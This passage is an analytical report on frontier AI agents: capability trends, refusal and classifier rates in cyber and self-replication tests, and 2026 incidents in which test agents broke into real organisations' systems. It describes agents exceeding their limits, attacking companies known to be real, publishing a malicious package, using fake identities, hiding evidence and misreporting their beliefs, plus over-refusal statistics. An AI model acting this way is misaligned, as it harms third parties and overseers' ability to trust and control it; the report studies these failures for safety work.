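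On these figures, the horizon grew 3.6-fold from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and 2.5-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Palisade's success rate barely changed during the period with the larger proportional increase. The comparison is rough because METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and, in March 2026, corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the measurements. The estimate for Opus 4.6 also has a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and at the low end Opus 4.6 would hardly have improved on Opus 4.5.

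The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by only about 6 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates about five points with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so a six-point rise would make the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time a little over twice as long. Over the same period, the GPT models went from producing no working copies in Palisade's test to producing them in a third of runs.

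Success at everyday work also rose gradually. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Halving the chance of failure at each step would raise the rates to 48% and 36%, so a single, fairly even improvement could account for both gains. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users.

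How steady progress was depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a small gain in ability, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

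Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do. If so, a graph can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. This weakens claims of steady progress as much as claims of a leap. It matters less for access decisions, which mostly depend on whether an agent can do a particular harmful thing.

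### Did some abilities break away from the trend?

The strongest evidence of a real break in the trend comes from cybersecurity. AISI has a simulated network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. AISI also said that two models had exceeded its trends for cyber ability.

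The completed attacks are weaker evidence of a jump in ability than they seem. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended an attempt, an agent that averaged 16 steps would pass about 95% of the steps it tried and complete roughly one attempt in five. To complete three in ten, it would need to pass just over 96%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small improvement per step could lead to a first complete attack. Ten attempts are also too few to establish that the later checkpoint was better than the earlier one.

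AISI's statement about its trends is harder to explain this way, because a fitted trend already accounts for expected improvement. The usual reply is that overall indices stayed on course, and Naam notes that Epoch scores have risen steadily for years. A jump in cyber ability is consistent with that, because a combined index moves little when only one of its many components jumps. The cyber result is more relevant than the overall index to deciding whether an agent may run on a company network.

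The reply has also become harder to sustain since November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The company keeps its own version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate for the speed-up as a whole is less certain, at between 1.3 and 3 times, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

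A single jump by one model can look like faster progress if it falls near the end of a graph. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but thinks METR's scores for three unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fits well.

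If the jump was a one-time step, later releases should improve by about as much as releases did before it. If progress has sped up, each release brings more change than an equally spaced one did before, and a company has less time to find out what its new model can do.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can check little of this. The cause is also disputed. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research and rules out faster growth in training compute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that a faster rise in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its competitors. A change of pace at one company is therefore good evidence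 about that company's next models but much weaker evidence about other companies' models.

### Where the measurements run out

To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR produced three values instead of one.

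A ceiling like this can hide a jump in ability or make one appear where there was none. Two models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours would both complete nearly every task in the set, so the gap between their scores might depend on a few tasks. METR also skips some releases, so a graph of horizons can leave out the release in which a change occurred. In early September 2026, METR still listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a value.

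*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set contains much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful.

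Even as agents complete longer tasks in tests, a gap remains between tests and ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam studied agents' work inside AI companies and estimated that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The exact multiples are uncertain because he adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests.

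Self-replication on Palisade's targets is more like METR's tasks than like office work, because an agent can check whether the copy responds. Agents can also check whether many other attacks on computer systems have worked. Poor results on tasks that need judgement are therefore weak evidence that agents can't carry out such attacks.

### What can be forecast

People can forecast the average pace of progress better than they can forecast which release will first do a given task reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons of individual models were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

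A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as METR's more recent results indicate, the predicted date for models to reach a given task length can be off by almost five months in either direction. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 three months apart, so a forecast can have the pace exactly right and still miss by a release or more.

The pace of progress can change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though it noted a possible acceleration from 2024. At that seven-month rate, horizons would grow about sixfold in a year and a half. If they doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold over the same period.

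Counting the steps an agent completes can give an earlier warning than its overall success rate, but not always. In Palisade's test, Opus 4.5 finished only 16% of its runs but started a server in 70% of them, so the step counts could have shown that one repair would make it reliable at the whole task. GPT-5.1 moved the weights in a smaller share of runs than GPT-5 had and started a server in only one of 85 runs, so its step counts gave no warning that GPT-5.4, released four months later, would produce 12 working copies in 36 runs.

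## Do newer models refuse dangerous technical requests more often?

In Palisade's self-replication test, GPT-5 refused the task in 6% of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 33% and GPT-5.4 in 56%. Refusal rates for the Opus models did not rise steadily, at 0%, 14% and 10%.

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline success rates. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it overstates how often such a request produces a working copy. The last column below counts every run, including refusals.

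| Agent's model | Refusals | Refusal rate | 95% interval | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2–16% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 33% | 25–42% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 56% | 45–66% | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 0% | 0–10% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 14% | 7–27% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4–23% | 81% | 72.5% |

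The intervals for the three GPT models do not overlap, so the rise in their refusal rate is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the Opus models, the refusal rate probably rose slightly after Opus 4. If Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were equally likely to refuse, their six refusals would all come from Opus 4.5 only about 2% of the time. The counts are too small to tell whether Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 refuse at different rates. Ability rose in both families, but refusal rose steadily only in OpenAI's.

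Counting every run also widens the gap between the two newest models. Opus 4.6 was about twice as likely as GPT-5.4 to go ahead, and 2.4 times as likely to succeed when it did, so it produced a working copy about five times as often (29 of 40 runs against 12 of 82).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a third way of counting, in which OpenAI treats refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed one of its danger thresholds. This keeps it from mistaking a cautious model for an incapable one. By that rule, GPT-5.4 would score 71% on Palisade's test. The result is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since GPT-5.1 would score 33% without having made a single copy.

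These rates are for a single run, but a person can ask again. If runs were independent, five tries would give a 94% chance that GPT-5.4 goes ahead at least once and a 55% chance that it produces at least one working copy. Runs are probably not independent, because a model that declines a request once is likely to decline it again. OpenAI also tracks the risk from each account over time and can restrict or ban a user who keeps asking.

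### Where a refusal comes from

Models learn to refuse mostly in training. To train codex-1, an earlier model behind its coding agent, OpenAI generated a large set of artificial malware examples, each with a prompt, some code and a description of the computing environment. It trained the model to refuse some of these requests, answer others with only background or defensive information, and help with the rest. The examples included ambiguous cases because many techniques are dual-use, meaning attackers and defenders both need them.

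OpenAI later drew finer distinctions for GPT-5.3-Codex, dividing cybersecurity requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions on other people's systems. It trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse or de-escalate harmful ones. For high-risk dual use, the model is supposed to help as much as it can without giving the dangerous details, a kind of partial answer that a simple count of refusals misses.

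This training may partly explain why GPT-5.4 refused so often, since that model came out a month after GPT-5.3-Codex. But Air and colleagues did not test the cause, and OpenAI may have trained the two models differently.

How a model handles harmful requests also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a product usually puts before the user's message. Anthropic found that Opus 5, a 2026 release, handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from its Claude chat product than with no system prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic also tried reminding the model, each time it read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the reminder gave no extra protection with that model or with Opus 4.6. Anthropic now uses the reminder only with models that benefit from it.

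A hired security tester and a thief may type the same request, and the model usually cannot check who owns the target. In Palisade's study, the Qwen models often gave "unauthorized access" as their reason for refusing, although the researchers owned every server. Refusing was therefore not clearly right in that test, so a rising refusal rate there is not purely a gain in safety.

### Refusals and classifier blocks

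A refusal is part of the model's own output, whereas a safeguard classifier can stop a request that the model would have carried out.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, show the difference between a model's refusals and a classifier's blocks because they have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant classifiers and is available only to vetted partners. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives agent refusal rates only for Mythos 5, because a test of Fable 5 would mix the model's refusals with the classifiers' blocks.

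OpenAI built a two-stage monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then rates how dangerous each prompt or response is. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately hard examples, including some that an earlier version had missed. The second stage caught 78% of the risky prompts and 89% of the risky responses.

A classifier's block is easier to change than a model's refusal. Within two days of publishing the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic changed how one set of classifiers behaved, without releasing a new model. Changing the model's own refusals generally takes more training or a new system prompt.

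Outside testers may not be able to separate a model's behavior from the effects of the service that runs it. Palisade tested GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's service, and by then OpenAI had begun sending some risky requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to less capable models. If it also rerouted any of Palisade's requests, the GPT-5.4 results reflect that rerouting as well as the model's behavior.

### One model with three refusal rates

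Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs (62%) when Palisade started it on the first machine. At the second stage of the chain, where a copy had to attack a new target, it refused in none of 114 runs. At the third, it refused in 327 of 421 (78%).

The model's weights were the same throughout, and chance cannot explain the differences in refusal rates. If the model always refused at its overall average rate of 61%, 114 runs without a refusal would be practically impossible. The stages had different targets, and the researchers varied the prompts during the study. Air and colleagues describe the refusals as inconsistent and found that they depended on how the prompt presented the task, but they did not isolate what caused the drop to zero.

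How much refusals lower the success rate also depends on the stage. Counting them lowers the rate from 19% to 7% at the first stage and from 6% to 1.4% at the third, but leaves it at 9% at the second. Someone who measured refusals only at the first stage would have expected the model to decline most requests at the second, but it declined none.

A refusal rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. The GPT and Opus comparison is more reliable than most because all six models were tested with the same harness, target and seven prompt introductions. It still covers only one kind of task, and the published counts combine the results from all seven introductions.

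### What OpenAI's own tests recorded

Refusal rates on OpenAI's malware test are already so high that the test has almost no room left to show improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports scores of 98% for codex-1 and 100% for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) also reports 100% for a later release. The test uses a "golden set" of cases that OpenAI's policy experts put together.

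These results seem hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 6% refusal rate in Palisade's test. GPT-5-Codex had additional training that GPT-5 did not, which may partly explain the difference. The requests also differ. A request to write malware is more clearly harmful than a request to break into a practice server, so a perfect score on one kind of request is weak evidence about the other.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI measured how often models followed its cybersecurity policy on a mix of harmful, ambiguous and legitimate requests. These scores can't be compared with those in the malware series, because helping with a legitimate request also counts as following the policy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.1-Thinking but slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Thinking, an older general-purpose model. Newer models were not always stricter, and OpenAI notes that GPT-5.3-Codex was more helpful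 with legitimate work than GPT-5.2-Thinking.

Refusal rates can differ more between models of the same generation than between generations. On questions about practical biology lab knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The refusals made GPT-5.2-Thinking look less knowledgeable than it was.

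### What Anthropic's own tests recorded

Anthropic runs two tests that are closer to an agent's work. One gives the model malicious requests in Claude Code, such as creating malware, along with sensitive requests that Anthropic permits. The other tests whether the model will use a computer for harmful tasks, such as collecting data about people without permission. The table combines results from the April and June 2026 system cards.

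| Model | Malicious coding refused (April) | Malicious coding refused (June) | Permitted coding completed (April) | Permitted coding completed (June) | Malicious computer use refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% | – | 93.8% | – | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 76.6% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 95.2% | – | 94.8% | 81.7% |
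| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 90.3% | – | 99.6% | 85.7% |

The refusal rate for malicious coding requests rose sharply with Mythos Preview, stayed about the same with Opus 4.8 and then fell with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as its most capable model at the time. The fall was only five percentage points, or about three of the 61 malicious prompts. The computer-use results show no steady trend. Mythos Preview refused 105 of 112 tasks and Mythos 5 refused 96. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 within the margin of error.

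Scores are safer to compare within one column than across columns, because Anthropic changed its coding test between system cards. For the April card, it added 12 harder malicious cases. Older models did not consistently refuse the new requests to create ransomware, so they scored lower than Anthropic had previously reported. For the June card, it replaced the model that grades the answers. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by more than four points between April and June, although the model had not changed. A difference in settings may have contributed, because the April test was run with the reminder about malicious files.

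Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 release, that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

High refusal rates in conversation do not carry over to agents. In the April card, Sonnet 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of the difficult harmful requests in chat, but it refused only 81% of malicious requests in Claude Code. The two sets of requests differ, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. OpenAI likewise does not consider its conversational tests a good guide to the real-world risk of its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

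### When refusals block legitimate work

Over-refusal means declining a request that the developer's policy permits. In cybersecurity it mostly affects defenders, who need to scan networks, test websites for weaknesses and read the results of authorised attacks. OpenAI also mentions programmers who work on an operating system's core, because their code can resemble malware.

Mythos Preview refused the largest share of malicious coding requests in Anthropic's June comparison but completed the smallest share of permitted ones, failing on about one in eleven. Mythos 5 failed on about one in 280. Which model is preferable depends partly on how common malicious requests are. If 100 of 10,000 cybersecurity requests were malicious (an invented figure) and the test results applied to all 10,000, Mythos Preview would comply with about five malicious requests and fail on about 880 legitimate ones.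 Mythos 5 would comply with about ten and fail on about 36.

Most companies would probably accept five more malicious requests to avoid more than 800 failures, unless one of those five could cause very serious damage. Both models would fail less often in real use, because Anthropic chose sensitive requests for the test, and these cause more failures than everyday ones.

A model with better judgement can refuse more malicious requests while completing more permitted ones, as Mythos 5 did compared with Sonnet 4.6. A model that only becomes more cautious will refuse more of both, so a rising refusal rate is hard to interpret without the matching figure for legitimate requests. Palisade's test has no such figure, so GPT-5.4's 56% could reflect better judgement, more caution or both.

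Classifiers can also hinder defenders. On OpenAI's hard examples, only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the responses that the monitor flagged were risky. OpenAI accepts these false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. The false alarms also give people more cases to review, which can delay the discovery of a real attacker. The share of false alarms in ordinary traffic may be quite different, because the examples included many borderline cases.

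### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so its success rate in runs where it didn't refuse is a better guide to the risk from a determined person. Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59 runs, and it succeeded in 27% of all runs but 33% of those where it didn't refuse. Using the 33% figure assumes that the extra training would leave the model's other skills intact.

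Anthropic's testing shows that refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. To measure what Mythos Preview could do in a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic used a version with less training to avoid harm. That version completed about 60% of the steps in a voter-suppression scenario and 42% in a scenario about inflaming social divisions. The version that Anthropic gave to partners completed almost none, because it generally refused from the start.

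The newer Qwen models hardly needed such treatment for Palisade's task. Qwen3.6-35B never refused in 31 runs, and its predecessor of the same size refused once in 26, so refusals did not increase to offset the newer model's higher success rate.

### Requests with nothing to refuse

All these tests start with a request that is harmful or looks suspicious. An agent can also do damage after an ordinary request, such as one to clean up a folder. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across changes a user had made during the task.

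To reduce this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. A refusal rate cannot measure whether this training worked, because the user does not ask for anything the model should refuse.

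## What have agents done on real systems, and did earlier tests foresee it?

In 2026, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real organisations' computer systems while taking security tests. The agents were supposed to break into practice systems, and nobody had asked them to attack those organisations.

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI models escaped from a sealed sandbox and then broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August report on the attack says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thinks the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world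 systems during testing* adds that an agent entered another outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and did. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

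All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also put no limits on where the agent could look for the hidden text.

The UK's AISI reported another case in August, from tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on. The table compares Anthropic's four incidents with AISI's most serious run.

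| Agent's model | Instructions about the internet | Actual access | Outcome | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No access available | Open by mistake | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The agent used up its text allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | No access available | Open by mistake | Downloaded a real company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
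| Claude Mythos 5 | No access available | Open by mistake | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Anthropic's internal research model | No access available | Open by mistake | Broke into one company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | No instruction to avoid it | Open by design | Submitted malicious code to an open-source project under false identities | A human maintainer refused the code |

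Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs, four of which came from the same exercise and hit the same company. The number of faulty exercises therefore mattered more than the number of runs, and dividing seven by the number of runs searched would give a misleading rate.

Few of the victims seem to have noticed the activity. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident.

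### The AISI tests

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two practice networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One run could include several such actions, so the count of 17 is not a failure rate for Mythos 5.

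Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers and had not told the models to stay off the internet. These conditions make the outcome less surprising, but they do not explain the deception. In the most serious run, the agent endorsed its own code from fake accounts and emailed the project's developers under invented names. The Record reports that when a GitHub user exposed the malware, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and called the malicious content an accident. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

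AISI knows of no real-world harm from the tests but called the episode "a serious security incident", according to Pinsent Masons. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later assessed the case too and found the model's behaviour severe.

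### Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission

Opus 4.7 had to find a name hidden in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without finding it, the agent looked elsewhere and found a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional company's. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read their data and deleted an account. In three other runs of the exercise, agents attacked the same real company.

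Judging by its written reasoning (the text a model produces while working out what to do next), the agent knew that the company was real. To find out why it carried on, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript by cutting it at chosen points, adding a question or changing a detail, and letting the model continue.

Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when the researchers asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when they asked whether the model had permission to enter the system. But when they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it did not. In replays of key moments without such questions, ownership or permission came up in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

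On average, the model estimated a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which should have been enough to make it pause.

The researchers then changed what the agent could see, adding evidence either that the company was real or that the agent lacked permission.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned the system or tried to get past its login | Any activity against the company |
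|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message to the agent forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the agent had already accepted that. Signs that the agent lacked permission made a large difference, especially to the more intrusive actions. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, the drop from 69% to 23% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rate behind the 0% could still be as high as about 7%.

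### Mythos 5 called the internet a simulation

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the worst of its four. The agent decided early on to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, because it expected its fictional target to install the package. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic notes in its July report that a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

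Early in the run, the agent reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it found showed the year as 2026, which was the actual year. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the agent mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the agent clearly treated incoming evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

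Its answers also changed as the run went on. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% about 180 actions later, and was close to zero by the time it published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

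The replays tested whether the agent would have stopped if it had understood its situation better. When it was given extra evidence that the situation was real, just before committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. When it was told unmistakably that the system was live on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

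A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task worked well if it was recent. When the reminder was the last thing in the agent's context, the agent stopped in 90% of replays. That fell to 55% after the agent had taken one more turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. A company that states the limits once, at the start of a job lasting many hours, may therefore get much less protection than a short test of the same instruction would suggest.

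To check whether the model really believed that the internet was simulated, the researchers used a tool that describes its internal activity in ordinary language. Of 234 actions in which the agent wrote that its surroundings were simulated, 44 (19%) came with a description indicating that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The replays matter more for decisions about access, because the agent was about as likely to go ahead whether or not it wrote that the target might be real.

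### Two agents without a way to stop

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task with a command, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it searched for other routes, reached an outside organisation's machine and took it over.

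This agent never said its environment was simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in about 1% it said they might belong to someone else. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others, largely because the agent tried to stop, but it has also investigated this one less closely.

The internal research model was in a similar position. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, halfway through the task, and the model went looking for it. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

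In July, Anthropic took this stop as an encouraging sign, but in replays from the same point, the agent backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic points out that if the chances were not independent, the agent might never have stopped.

Allowing the agent to quit had a much larger effect. In another replay, the researchers told the research model that if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command without losing marks. When its target went down, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays of the later period, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

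Anthropic did not report the same experiment for the early Opus 4.6, so nobody knows whether a working command would have prevented that incident. It seems likely that it would have, since the agent tried to stop before it attacked anyone.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In its July report, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic argued that the models had some reason to mistake real systems for parts of the exercise, because it had told them they had no internet access.

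By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both weak security and the models' behaviour. On 9 September, it withdrew its July interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness, which means continuing even when the next step could cause harm.

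The follow-up questions showed how unreliable Mythos 5's statements were. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. In replays where it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases, claiming to be certain that everything was simulated, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

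The July report's interpretation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because that agent recognised that the company was real while attacking it. The report also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since the newest of the three was the one that stopped. The replays of that stop and the discovery that the older Opus 4.6 had tried to abort weaken that idea.

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But the open connection explains only how the agents could reach real companies, not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real or why Mythos 5 kept going after so many signs that it should stop. In the formula for harm per run, the configuration mistake removed the barrier, and the models' faults raised the chance that the agent would try.

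Nearly all the detailed analysis of the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people judge its models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check that case. METR has also agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

METR has since published a report and a review, but neither is the outcome of that investigation. The Indian Express describes the report, a November publication on the pace of research at Anthropic, as separate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

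### What tests before release had shown

Anthropic's audits before release found milder forms of both faults but did not show that behaviour this severe was possible. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical. Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for users' login details. Both examples appeared in system cards, so a careful reader could have known that the models sometimes reasoned their way past a limit, but not that one would keep doing so for hours on the open internet.

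Anthropic's audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. They also included too few impossible tasks and too few runs lasting thousands of turns, and Anthropic is now adding both. The Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 transcripts each contained more than 1,800 actions.

One earlier result might have served as a warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach it limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released this version, which employees had found much more usable.

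Anthropic now thinks leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider set of these tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The original tests got the direction of the effect right but were too noisy to show how large it was.

A lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety when the developer has not searched its own transcripts. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's machine, but nobody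 knew. The break-in does not refute METR's conclusion, which concerned catastrophes and the released model.

Anthropic has since added tests that recreate these situations. In simulated versions of the exercises, its newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful packages. Such tests should catch a repeat of the known incidents, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

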